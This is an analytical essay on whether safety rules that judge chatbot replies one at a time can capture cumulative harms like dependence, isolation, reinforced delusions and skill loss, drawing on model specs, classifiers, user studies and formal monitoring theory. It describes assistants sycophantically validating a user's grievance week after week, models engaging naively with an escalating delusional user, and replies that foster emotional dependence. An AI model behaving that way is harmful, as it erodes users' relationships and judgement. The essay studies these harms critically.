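# Can Safety Rules for Single AI Responses Capture Harms That Build Up Over Many Interactions?

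## Harm in one response and harm over time

A language-model assistant, or chatbot, is a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers messages in ordinary language. Its language model writes each reply using the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any stored notes about the user. People use chatbots for code and homework, and also for company and marriage advice. Developers mostly check safety by examining replies one at a time. But some suspected harms of chatbots, such as dependence, withdrawal from friends, reinforced delusions and loss of skill, may show only after weeks of use in which every reply looked acceptable. The question is whether safety rules written for single replies can deal with such harms.

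Developers set out their rules in a model specification, a published document saying how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's specification covers the model but not the rest of the product, such as memory and monitoring, and that the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction. Developers also run moderation classifiers, separate models that label whether a message or exchange belongs to a harm category. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to one such classifier, lists thirteen categories, among them harassment, violence and instructions for self-harm, but none that covers dependence, isolation or loss of skill. For each category, the classifier returns a flag and a score between 0 and 1.

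A per-response policy is a safety rule that passes or fails one model output at a time, whatever information it uses to do so. A rule that uses a year of past messages to assess the current reply is still a per-response policy, because it can pass or fail only that reply.

How much an assistant can draw on from past conversations depends on the product. A session is one uninterrupted conversation between a user and a chatbot, and without some form of memory, each new session starts with no information from earlier ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming* traces how ChatGPT acquired cross-session memory. From April 2024, the assistant could save notes, usually when a user told it to remember something. From April 2025, a background process also drew on past chats. A 2026 version builds its picture of the user from many conversations. Even then, the model works from a summary that is much smaller than the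 full interaction history, meaning everything that one user and a system have exchanged across all sessions.

### A quarrel, week after week

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) give an example of the problem in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. A user who has had a disagreement asks an assistant whether it proves that other people cannot be trusted. The reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading of what happened and contains nothing prohibited. The user asks again a week later, and again the week after. Over these sessions, the assistant keeps validating the same account, learns which explanations the user accepts, and tailors its reassurance more and more closely to the user.

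A reviewer who read any one of these replies on its own would have no reason to fail it. Li and colleagues worry about the direction of the whole exchange, which may encourage the user to reflect or may gradually make other explanations harder to consider. They present the case as an illustration and do not claim that every system behaves this way.

The experimental evidence is mixed even for the first week of this story. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,099 people in a single conversation about a conflict. Some talked to a sycophantic assistant, set up to agree with their views, and others to a neutral one. The sycophantic assistant did not lead people to blame the other person more or make them worse at taking that person's perspective. The researchers also cite earlier work in which one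 sycophantic conversation did leave people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. Both findings concern the effects of a single conversation, so they don't show what would happen by week ten.

### Four cases

Complaints about harmful chatbots mix together four situations that differ in the evidence an investigator needs: a single reply, a transcript, repeated observations of one person, or a sample of many people.

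A single reply can be harmful in itself, as when an assistant gives working instructions for a weapon or abuses the user. The fault is in the text, which anyone can copy and inspect. Sometimes only a reader who knows what came before can see the fault. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look benign alone but alarming after signs of distress in an earlier chat. The company's remedy is the "safety summary", a short factual note that records those signs for later chats, for now only where suicide, self-harm or harm to others is at stake. In these cases the history reveals a danger that already exists, and one particular reply can still make matters worse or better. In the quarrel, the history is the suspected cause of the harm, and no particular reply stands out.

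**Drift within one conversation.** *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harmful behavior that a test of one prompt and one answer misses. The behavior may be compositional, meaning that each reply appears benign but the repeated pattern has a worrying cumulative effect. It may also be emergent, meaning that it surfaces only after several turns.

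Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, simulated a long decline of this kind. They sent fifteen models the same thirty messages, written as one message a day from an isolated, sleepless man sliding into psychosis, and had four evaluators rate how far each reply showed recognition of his state. Four models stayed at the lowest stage, "naive engagement", throughout, although their replies offered less factual explanation and more emotional support as the man got worse. The man was fictional and the script did not react to the replies, so the study documents how the models responded but cannot show an effect on anyone. All fifteen models are also from older generations. Sterna and colleagues remark that each reply in such an exchange may appear benign while the conversation as a whole does not, but their ratings did not test whether a reviewer would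 have passed the replies one by one.

**Change in one user across sessions.** In the main experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with an assigned assistant every other day for three weeks or had no assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people, and the researchers had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so this is a modest finding. It is useful here because the chat history reset after every conversation, so the assistant could not drift between sessions and any change that built up was in the users.

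The timing of a user's messages can provide information that the words do not. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who mentions signs of depression ten times. Ten mentions in a single chat may come from curiosity or from exploring a topic, while the same ten spread over ten weekly sessions may suggest that the user is at higher risk. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, and a system that registers only the text cannot distinguish them.

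Some shifts are visible only across many users. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a language model as they liked. Extensive use was associated with a rise of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on the question. There is nothing wrong with a neutral essay, and a reviewer could read every one of them without objecting. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. A second comparison avoids that problem by using 86 essays from 2021 that people had revised after expert feedback. Three models revised the same drafts with the same feedback, and their revisions were large and moved the essays the same way, while the human revisions were small and went in many directions.

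*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a theoretical version of the same worry, in which help from a shared model may make each writer easier to understand while the population's language grows less diverse. No writer in this scenario has a complaint. The effect also doesn't require anyone to use the model for long, because it can add up across people as well as over weeks.

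### Four classes of long-term effect

The cases above concern where an investigator would have to look. Mitchell and colleagues sort what might be building up there into four classes. They define longitudinal effects as impacts that become more pronounced, or only appear, as the interaction continues.

| Class | An example | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | A user relies on the assistant emotionally and human relationships suffer | Social habits shift only under sustained use |
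| Cognitive | A user hands over reasoning and memory, and the skill decays | Decay comes from lack of practice, which no single session shows |
| Epistemic | Steady affirmation entrenches a delusional belief | Risk rises with accumulated context; models handle the same content safely in brief exchanges |
| Clinical | Use becomes compulsive and the user struggles to control it | The rate and degree of use escalate |

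The epistemic class is the broadest, since it also includes political views that slowly converge, persuasion in small amounts over many sessions, and drift in a person's goals and values. It overlaps with the clinical class, which includes the worsening of existing mental illness. A patient whose delusion grows stronger over a month of chatting belongs in both. Compulsive use has a precedent in the diagnosis of gaming disorder, and the cognitive class has one in satellite navigation. Mitchell and colleagues point out that earlier research linked reliance on navigation devices to a decline in people's spatial skills.

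Their definition also combines two kinds of effect that matter differently for a safety rule. An effect that becomes more pronounced with time is presumably present in a faint form at the start, so a sensitive enough early test might detect it. Emotional attachment could be like this, since they say the bond strengthens as the assistant remembers more. An early test can't detect an effect that only surfaces later. Loss of skill seems to be the clearer example, because on day one the user can still do the task unaided.

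### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues argue that AI safety work systematically underestimates harms that depend on histories of use, an error they call trajectory neglect. They say it occurs when safety assessments prioritize vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They most want to block the inference that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable reply in the sample. They add that sampling longer conversations does not make this inference sound if the assessors still label only the final answer.

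Competent people make this mistake partly because harm in a single response is easier to notice. One engineer can send a dangerous answer to another, but a slow loss of confidence in one's friends leaves no comparable record. The cause of gradual harm is also hard to establish. If someone becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because they were lonely, or both. To measure such harm, researchers must choose which outcome to track, for how long, against what baseline, and in which people, since an average can hide a subgroup that is doing badly. Tests of outputs mostly avoid these choices.

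Social media companies faced a version of this problem earlier. *Addressing Cumulative Online Harms Through Human Rights Law* (Baghdasaryan, 2025) quotes TikTok's 2021 announcement that it would try to break up runs of similar videos, on subjects such as extreme dieting or sadness, that might be "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". TikTok could change the mix because the videos already existed. An assistant has no such stock to reshuffle, because it composes each reply to meet the user's latest objection. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this links the system's adaptation and the user's response more closely than a feed does.

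A harm that is hard to see, attribute and measure is also easy to allege, so Li and colleagues do not count long use or a change in the user as harm in itself. People ask for advice in order to change their minds or their conduct, and a good assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. Anyone who claims harm must therefore name an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to the use of the AI. In the quarrel example, "the user now trusts people less" is not quite enough, since some people have good reason to trust a particular person less. "The user has broken with friends who did nothing wrong" would be an adverse outcome, and so would "the user can no longer consider another explanation", if someone could find a way to test it.

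That condition splits the original question in two. The first part concerns what a rule can express, including whether a verdict on tonight's reply can take proper account of the previous nine weeks and whether any single reply in the series is the right one to fail. The second concerns what anyone can measure, including whether repeated reassurance really does leave users worse off, which users it affects, and how much of it causes harm. Progress on one part does not guarantee progress on the other. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a reader can categorize a reply from the text alone, but finding out what the reply did to someone requires studying that person. They add that once experiments on people have tied a behavior to an outcome, developers can test for the behavior alone, with little effort, as a proxy for the harm. Without such a link for repeated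 reassurance, a developer could write a rule against it but would not know whether the rule protected anyone.

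## What published rules and moderation systems judge

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI added a rule about companionship, "Respect real-world ties", to its specification, the Model Spec. In that day's version (OpenAI, 2025), the rule has "root" authority, so neither users nor outside developers can switch it off. It forbids the assistant to engage anyone in a relationship that undermines their "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". A single reply does not remove a person's desire for company, so the rule addresses a harm that builds up over many interactions.

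OpenAI illustrates the rule with four examples, each with one user message, one acceptable reply and one violation. In the first violation, a user reports romantic feelings for the assistant, and the assistant claims a special connection and adds, "I see you like they never could". In the second, a user is thinking of dropping all their friends, and the assistant agrees that people let you down and suggests relying on it. In the third, a user asks whether to leave their partner, and the assistant says yes without qualification. In the fourth, a user feels lonely tonight, and the assistant says it wishes it could be there to hold them.

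These examples reduce a harm that builds up over time to something close to a list of warning phrases. They include replies in which the assistant flirts, makes big decisions for the user, claims to understand them better than anyone else does, or disparages their friends. A reviewer can spot such a reply in seconds, and a developer can train a model not to write it. If attachment grows mainly because the assistant tries to win the user's affection, preventing these replies could avert a good deal of harm.

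The list doesn't cover dependence that grows out of good replies. The approved answer to the lonely user expresses sympathy, includes "I'm here if you'd like to talk", and offers to chat about something else instead. Any sensible reviewer would pass it, even on the hundredth evening in a row, when the user may have stopped calling anyone else. The replies in the earlier example of the weekly quarrel would pass too, unless one of them suggested giving up on people.

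The approved answer about romantic feelings comes closest to addressing the actual harm. In it, the assistant tells the user that the feelings are fine as long as they don't affect real-life relationships or lead to withdrawal from what matters. The test is reasonable, but it concerns months of someone's life, and the assistant leaves it to the user, who may not be the best judge if they are withdrawing.

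OpenAI keeps the Spec's examples short on purpose. In its March 2026 account of the Spec, it explains that they should make a distinction clear and need not "simulate a full realistic conversation". The rule's wording is broader than its examples, so a model could in principle apply it to a pattern it noticed over many sessions. But the section gives no guidance on how to notice one.

The company has since revised the document at least three times. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes in December 2025 and August 2026, both largely about teenagers. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, reproduces OpenAI's summary of another revision on October 29, 2026. That revision groups the guidance under five values, including human agency and care, and adds material on memory and personalization. OpenAI also adjusted some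 default behaviors, so the current wording on companionship may differ from the 2025 text. Better guidance on memory could change what a model considers before it answers, though the model would still decide each answer separately.

### Delusions and self-harm

The rule against encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania is easier to apply, because the warning sign is usually in the user's message. In one of OpenAI's examples, a reviewer can tell the good reply from the bad one by reading a single exchange. The user feels incredible after two nights without sleep, senses universal truths coming closer, and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The bad reply lists flights, while the good one remarks on the lack of sleep and encourages the user to rest and talk to someone.

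In the Spec, OpenAI judges a reply against whatever the model can see. When a user writes that newscasters on television can read their thoughts, OpenAI approves a reply that calls this interesting, mentions coincidence and asks about times when the pattern failed. When the user adds that the newscasters are causing stress, OpenAI marks the same reply as having "minor issues" because it overlooks the distress. Each of these examples contains a single user message, and none covers a user who has brought up the newscasters every day for a month and received the approved reply each time.

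The default instruction in a neighboring section, on mental health conversations, is that the assistant should never change or quit the conversation. That makes sense for someone in crisis, who may feel rejected if the assistant changes the subject, but someone who has spent forty evenings going over the same grievance with the assistant may be helped more by ending the conversation. An instruction can be right for nearly every individual reply and still help keep a harmful pattern going.

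### A promise about training

OpenAI has also made a commitment about its own conduct. The 2025 Spec, under the heading "No other objectives", bars the model from pursuing revenue for the company. In March 2026, OpenAI described the commitment more broadly, saying it intends to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It listed this among its promises about its intentions in training, which go beyond measurable model behavior. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes the company as saying, similarly, that it is "not trying to maximize the time you spend with ChatGPT".

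A single reply sometimes shows a sales motive. The Spec's example is an assistant telling a free-plan user who is short of money that they should definitely upgrade. The section has no matching example of a reply meant to increase time on site, and it is hard to think of a good one. The closest may be a teaser such as "You'll never believe…". In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to one of its models would reduce such phrasing. The company presented this as an improvement in tone, but teasers also invite the user to send another message.

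A model could drop every teaser and still have been trained with rewards for long conversations. To check OpenAI's commitment, an outsider would need to know which signals the company rewarded in training and which measurements decided whether a new version was released. Because of the word "non-beneficial", someone would also have to work out which hours with a chatbot benefited the user. The commitment comes closer than any list of phrases to addressing the source of harm that builds up over many interactions, but nobody can verify it by reading replies.

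### What OpenAI leaves to other systems

OpenAI argues for detailed rules partly because the assistant can rely only on the current interaction. It says a model rarely knows a user's full situation, what the user will do with an answer, or what safeguards exist outside the model. In its view, specific guidance replaces many separate guesses and makes similar prompts more likely to get similar answers.

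The current interaction can include some history. The 2025 Spec tells the model to interpret instructions in the light of "user history if available". It also mentions the time between messages, but only as a clue to whether the user has changed the subject. ChatGPT shortens conversations that are too long for the model to process, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI notes that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. This makes a slow change in the user easy to miss, because the early messages that would show how they used to talk are among the most likely to be cut.

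OpenAI's Spec says that spamming and scamming are hard to address through model behavior because the harm lies in how people use the text afterwards. OpenAI deals with them mainly "at a system level". Elsewhere, the Spec lists examples of such measures, including blocking requests and monitoring for unusual activity, and gives as one reason that the model often lacks enough context to decide.

Both passages are about users who misuse the assistant, usually against other people, but the reasoning applies at least as well to dependence. Whether a comforting reply did any harm also depends on what happened after the model wrote it, and the model lacks the context to tell. OpenAI does not draw this conclusion in the companionship section, where it relies on the model's choice of words to address dependence.

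### Rules for teenagers

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments: to put teen safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and support, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be open about what they can expect. The model should take extra care with subjects including self-harm, disordered eating, romantic roleplay and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. When the company is not confident of someone's age, it applies the teenage rules and lets adults prove their age.

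The revision of August 18, 2026 went further on relationships. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* adds that the model should not call itself a friend. Most of these rules are easy to check in a single reply, except the one on emotional dependence, which a reply can encourage without any telltale wording.

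Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said that in developing these rules, staff identified "hypothetical cues" in the model's language that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with it (Fortune, 2026). These cues are guesses about what causes such relationships. Some are probably right, but only studies of teenagers could establish which ones matter and whether removing them reduces dependence.

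A chatbot's warmth could cause harm that builds up over time without showing in any single phrase. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, points out that teenagers can still set ChatGPT to be friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic, although the rules forbid it to encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI responds that customization can make the product feel personal without blurring the line between a tool and a human relationship. That may be right, but the warmth setting affects the tone of every reply while it is on. A reviewer looking for forbidden sentences could find none and still not know how months of extra warmth had affected the user.

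### How a moderation classifier reaches a verdict

A specification guides the model that writes the reply, whereas a moderation classifier scores text or images for each harm category, often during the conversation. The developer picks a threshold and decides what should happen when a score exceeds it. The system flags a message that scores 0.6 if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones.

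A product can block a flagged message, send it to a human reviewer, or pass the conversation to a different model. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT was automatically sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to models that handled them better.

Classifiers differ in how much of a conversation they receive and which part they judge. OpenAI's general moderation guide, discussed earlier, covers a tool that scores whatever a developer submits. The company also offers approved organizations a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which Releasebot lists among OpenAI's November 2026 releases. The classifier's scores help trained reviewers decide what to look at first, and people make the final decision. Meta's Llama Guard 3, an openly available classifier from 2024, can take a whole conversation as input, but under its standard instructions it judges only the last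 message.

OpenAI similarly tests compliance with its own Spec, but with a grader instead of a moderation classifier. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts, each a short conversation that tests one clause of the Spec. The model under test writes one reply. A second model then reads the Spec, the conversation, the reply and a brief note on what compliance would mean in this case, and scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

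| System | Input | Output | What the verdict covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's general moderation model | Whatever the developer submits | A flag and a score for each of thirteen categories | The submitted content |
| OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier | An image | Scores for likely abuse material, including AI-generated material | That image |
| Llama Guard 3 | A conversation and a list of categories | Safe or unsafe, with any categories violated | The last message |
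| Model Spec Evals grader | The Spec, a short conversation, one reply and a note on compliance | A score from 1 to 7 | The reply |

Llama Guard uses earlier messages only as context for the last one. The general moderation model is more flexible, since a developer could submit a month of conversation for scoring, but it has no category for dependence.

Adding up the scores of individual replies would not solve this. Each reassuring message in the weekly quarrel would probably score close to zero in every category, so the total after ten weeks would still be small. Even a larger total would measure something else, such as how often the user mentioned violence. A developer would need a new category and a way to recognize it across sessions. Llama Guard's users can write their own categories, so they could quickly add one called "emotional dependence", but finding out whether the messages it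 flagged came before any harm would take far longer.

### Anthropic's approach to reliance

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, relies less on examples of forbidden language. In the constitution it published for its models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on it. Relying on Claude for working code is fine for someone who doesn't want to learn programming, but it may not be for someone who has said they want to improve their own skills. When a person seeks emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

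Anthropic's test of what the user would endorse on reflection addresses the harm more directly than a list of phrases does. It also covers loss of skill, which OpenAI's companionship rule does not mention. But it is harder to check, because two reviewers can disagree about what the user would endorse, and neither can settle the matter from the transcript. Claude has to make the same guess from whatever it can see, and it still has to act on that guess one reply at a time.

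### Why developers judge one reply at a time

There are good reasons to judge replies one at a time. Many of the worst things a chatbot can do, such as explaining how to make a weapon, happen within one reply, and checking that reply can prevent the harm before the user reads it. With a slow harm, some of the damage has already happened by the time anyone has evidence of it.

Rules of this kind are also easy to understand. OpenAI wants a reader to be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader will recognize as clearly following or breaking the rules. Public rules let people tell whether a strange reply is a fault or a deliberate choice, and argue for a different rule. OpenAI contrasts this with simply telling a model to "be helpful and safe", which would leave the model to settle all the disputed cases on its own.

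Developers can test such rules easily and often. Guo and Wolfe report March 2026 results in which compliance with the Spec was 72 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for the much later GPT-5.4 Thinking. They warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. But a company can run the same prompts on each new model and see where compliance has fallen. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications, and a test like this gives them definite results to report.

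Judging single items and counting the verdicts across many users can also reveal a problem within days. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. A study of whether that version made people lonelier would have taken months, and the model might have been obsolete by the time the study ended.

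Privacy may be the strongest argument for judging single responses. Checking for weapon instructions requires only the reply and perhaps a few earlier messages, which can be discarded immediately. Checking for growing dependence requires keeping a record of someone's private conversations, having some idea of what a healthy social life looks like for that person, and acting on an inference that could be wrong. Most of the mistakes would affect people with unusual lives. ChatGPT's memory already keeps some of this information, but storing it to improve answers is different from analyzing it for signs of a problem the user has not raised.

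Per-response rules have advantages in privacy and speed whatever their subject, but how legible and testable they are depends on what they cover. Two readers can easily agree on whether a reply contains the words "you mean the world to me", but will find it much harder to agree on whether a relationship is undermining someone's desire for company, which is what OpenAI's rule forbids. The compliance rate would also miss this kind of harm, because a model could pass every prompt about companionship while its users grew more dependent on it. Guo and Wolfe list longer conversations among their next steps, which should help with drift inside one chat. Detecting dependence that builds up over separate chats would need a test that also follows the user.

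## What a rule about one response can express

Every rule and classifier described so far judges one item at a time, but the information used to judge it can range from the text of the reply alone to details of the user's life outside the chat. That information largely determines which harms a rule can address. Each row of this table adds information to the row above.

| Information the rule uses | What it can pick up | People it must treat alike |
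|---|---|---|
| The reply | Abuse, or instructions for a weapon | A novelist and a person in crisis who receive the same text |
| The user's message and the reply | A mention of two nights without sleep | A user on the first evening and a user on the hundredth |
| The whole conversation | Distress that grows over an hour | Someone who opens a new chat every night and someone who opens one a year |
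| The full interaction history | The same request on a hundred evenings | Two people who write the same messages, only one of whom still sees friends |
| The history and the user's life outside the chat | Withdrawal from friends | Two people in the same situation who will react differently |

### Two users with the same message

Suppose Anna tells an assistant, for the first time, that she feels lonely tonight. Ben has sent the same message every evening for a hundred days and has stopped calling his friends. A developer wants a rule that allows a comforting reply to Anna but forbids the same reply to Ben.

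A rule that uses only tonight's exchange will be wrong about either Anna or Ben, because they need different verdicts and the rule gives them the same one. Let *x* be the information the rule receives and *f(x)* its verdict. Anna and Ben sent the same message and would get the same reply, so *x* is the same for both, and therefore *f(x)* is too.

A better classifier or a panel of psychiatrists who read only the exchange would not help, because either would improve *f* without changing *x*. Deciding at random would not help either. A rule that fails the reply with probability *p* wrongly fails it for Anna with probability *p* and wrongly passes it for Ben with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

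A rule that uses the full history can distinguish Anna from Ben, but not Ben from Carl, who has sent the same hundred messages and sees friends every weekend without mentioning it. The assistant could ask Carl whether he has seen anyone lately, and an honest answer would add that fact to the transcript. If a product works from a summary of past chats, the rule can also fail to distinguish users whose histories differ, because different histories can produce the same summary.

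The proof assumes that the right verdict differs between Anna and Ben, and someone could reject that. Perhaps Ben would still be worse off without comfort on the hundredth evening. Then a rule that ignores history makes no mistake about this pair, and any fault lies elsewhere, for instance in notifications that bring him back every night.

### Small amounts that pass

Suppose that someone could measure harm in units, that a user comes to harm once the total exceeds 100, and that each reply adds 0.5. A rule that fails any reply adding more than 1 unit would pass every reply, even though the total exceeds 100 at reply 201.

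To guarantee that 10,000 replies never take a user past 100 units, the developer would have to lower the cap to 0.01 units per reply (100 divided by 10,000). An ordinary reply is fifty times that limit, so the rule would fail it even for a user who sends only ten messages and accumulates 5 units. If the developer doesn't know the maximum number of replies a user will receive, no cap above zero can guarantee that the total stays within 100.

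All of this assumes that harm doesn't fade. If 1 percent of the total fades between one reply and the next, replies that add 0.5 never push it above 50, because at that level the amount that fades equals the amount added. The original cap of 1 would then always be safe, because it would keep the total from exceeding 100. If only 0.2 percent fades, replies that add 0.5 push the total past 100 at reply 256. Whether a cap on each reply is enough therefore depends on how quickly people recover, which careful drafting can't settle.

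### Carrying something forward

A rule that keeps a running total is still a per-response policy, and it can avoid the choice between a useless cap and an absurdly strict one. Suppose the total starts at zero and rises by 0.5 with each reply, and the rule fails any reply that would take the total past 100. The rule passes the first 200 replies and fails the 201st.

Let *S* be whatever the system stores between replies. For each new reply, the system applies the rule to *S* and the reply, then updates *S*. *S* may be a count, the remaining budget, or an estimate of the user's condition. If nothing shorter is enough, it can be the entire history. Any rule that depends only on the history so far can therefore be written as a rule about the next reply.

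When a rule depends on a counter, its verdict no longer makes sense from the reply alone. The 201st reply may match the first word for word, and a reviewer who saw only that reply would overturn the decision. OpenAI wants readers to be able to recognize a breach of its specification when they see one, which they could not do here without the counter.

### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists studied step-by-step rules of this kind long before chatbots. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property forbids some bad thing. A run that breaks it does so at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair the break. "The total never goes past 100" is a safety property. The 201st reply breaks it for good, even if the user later recovers completely, because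 the total still went past 100 during the run.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. "Ben gets back in touch with his friends" is an example. After five hundred evenings he might still call them tomorrow, so we can't pick out an evening when the requirement failed or a reply that should have been blocked. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Hopes for a user's wellbeing often have a large liveness component.

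Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proves that a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties. His monitors are automata, simple machines whose current state holds whatever they need from the past. A monitor that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file needs to store only one bit. One that checks each new value against the sum of all earlier values needs storage that grows without limit, though Schneider expects real policies to need only modest amounts. He also finds that letting a monitor make the program take a different step, instead of halting it, does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. A chatbot that replaces a reply can therefore enforce no more policies than one that stops.

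A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, so a developer might require that no user go thirty days without seeing a friend. Schneider discusses a similar rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a computing resource. A monitor can detect that time is running out, but it cannot stop time from passing. If the limit counts program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. An assistant can likewise enforce a limit of 200 replies by stopping, but it cannot prevent thirty days from passing or make the user see a friend.

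Developers can always enforce a stricter rule than the one they want, such as the cap of 0.01. Schneider points out that a stricter rule may also forbid acceptable runs, and that the strictest possible rule forbids every run.

### Rates across many users

Some goals apply to users as a group. A developer might want no more than one user in a hundred to become isolated. One user's isolation doesn't by itself break that rule, because the rate also depends on how many other users become isolated.

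*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes properties, which sort individual runs of a system into acceptable and unacceptable ones, from hyperproperties, which sort whole sets of runs. One example of a hyperproperty is a requirement that a system's mean response time over all its runs be no more than one second. No finite collection of slow runs can prove a violation, because enough fast runs could still bring the mean down. The same is true of the limit of one in a hundred, as long as new users keep arriving. But if the rule is that no more than ten users may ever become isolated, it takes the histories of just eleven isolated users to prove a violation.

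The worry about essays that drift toward neutrality has the same form, because the change is in the collection.

Claims about cause also require comparing histories. Clarkson and Schneider discuss noninterference, a security requirement that what ordinary users observe would be the same if users with secret clearance had issued no commands. To check it, an analyst must compare a run with another run in which those commands are missing. Similarly, checking the claim "The assistant did not make Ben lonelier" requires comparing Ben's year with the year he would have had without the assistant, and no log, however complete, contains that second year.

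*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys formal languages for stating such requirements and algorithms for checking them, including methods for monitoring. But a developer who finds that the rate has reached two in a hundred must still decide which replies to change, and for whom. Clarkson and Schneider note that one can approximate a limit on the mean by limiting the maximum in each run, which is an ordinary safety property. For chatbots, that would mean a limit for every user, including the many who would never have become isolated.

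### A budget that works

Differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group while limiting what they reveal about any member, has the kind of cumulative budget that a harm rule would need. It adds random noise to each answer so that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where ε (epsilon) measures the possible loss of privacy. When ε is 0.1, the limit is about 1.11.

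One such answer reveals very little, but many answers about the same people can reveal a lot. Ten answers at 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1, which means one person's data can change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most about 2.72. If the budget is 1, the system then refuses the eleventh question, even though it may be no more intrusive than the first. More refined accounting shows that the total over many answers grows roughly with the square root of their number, if one accepts a small probability that the guarantee fails.

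*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a related method for machines that learn by trial and error. A shield carries the remaining safety budget from step to step and updates it as the machine acts. If certain conditions hold at the start, the theorem guarantees that the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the initial budget.

Harm to chatbot users is much harder to add up than privacy loss. In differential privacy, the designer chooses the noise and so can calculate the largest possible loss without studying anyone. The harm from a comforting reply can't be calculated that way. The same words may help one user and harm another, and their effect may depend on what the user read the night before or how long they have slept. One reply can also undo the effect of another, whereas a published statistic can't be taken back. Refusing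 further queries protects the people in a database, but an assistant that stops answering may abandon someone who relies on it.

A harm budget would therefore need an estimate of how each reply affects each kind of user. Regulators face a similar task when they set exposure limits for workplace chemicals, but they have the advantage of knowing what they are measuring.

### Choosing replies by where they may lead

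In *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, Picano and Niyato (2026) try to build a per-response rule that stores an estimate of the user's condition. They assume that a relationship with a chatbot moves through five stages. The user first treats the chatbot as a tool, then attributes thoughts and feelings to it, adapts to its apparent social role, becomes attached to it in daily life, and finally lets it displace human relationships. The paper counts only the last stage as harm.

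The system can't observe the user's stage directly, so it estimates it. Small language models check each message for four cues, such as whether the user treats the system as a social partner or discloses something vulnerable. The system uses these cues and its own past replies to update the probability that the user is at each stage. It then picks one of five types of reply, and another language model writes the text. The types range from reinforcing companionship to redirecting the user to other people. Reinforcing companionship has a usefulness score of 1.00 and moves the user up the stages, while redirecting scores 0.25 and moves the user back down.

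To choose, the system considers plans that each set the type of the next two to seven replies and assume redirection after that, through the eighth turn. For each plan, it calculates the probability that the user reaches the last stage within those eight turns under three slightly different models of how the user reacts, and uses the highest of the three results. If the tolerance is 5 percent, a plan passes when that probability is 5 percent or less. A type of reply is allowed if at least one passing plan begins with it.

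The system picks the allowed type of reply that keeps open the largest total weight of likely, safe and useful futures. Seven replies can be planned in 78,125 ways, so Picano and Niyato train a neural network to estimate the weights. The system chooses again after the user's next message.

They tested the system on 600 simulated conversations of thirty turns each. A policy that always chose the most useful type of reply led to harm in 99.8 percent of them. The planner, using two-reply plans and a tolerance of 5 percent, reduced this to 2.7 percent. But a much simpler filter that used only the latest message had the same harm rate and almost the same usefulness (0.665 against 0.670). Memory and planning therefore offered little advantage in this setting.

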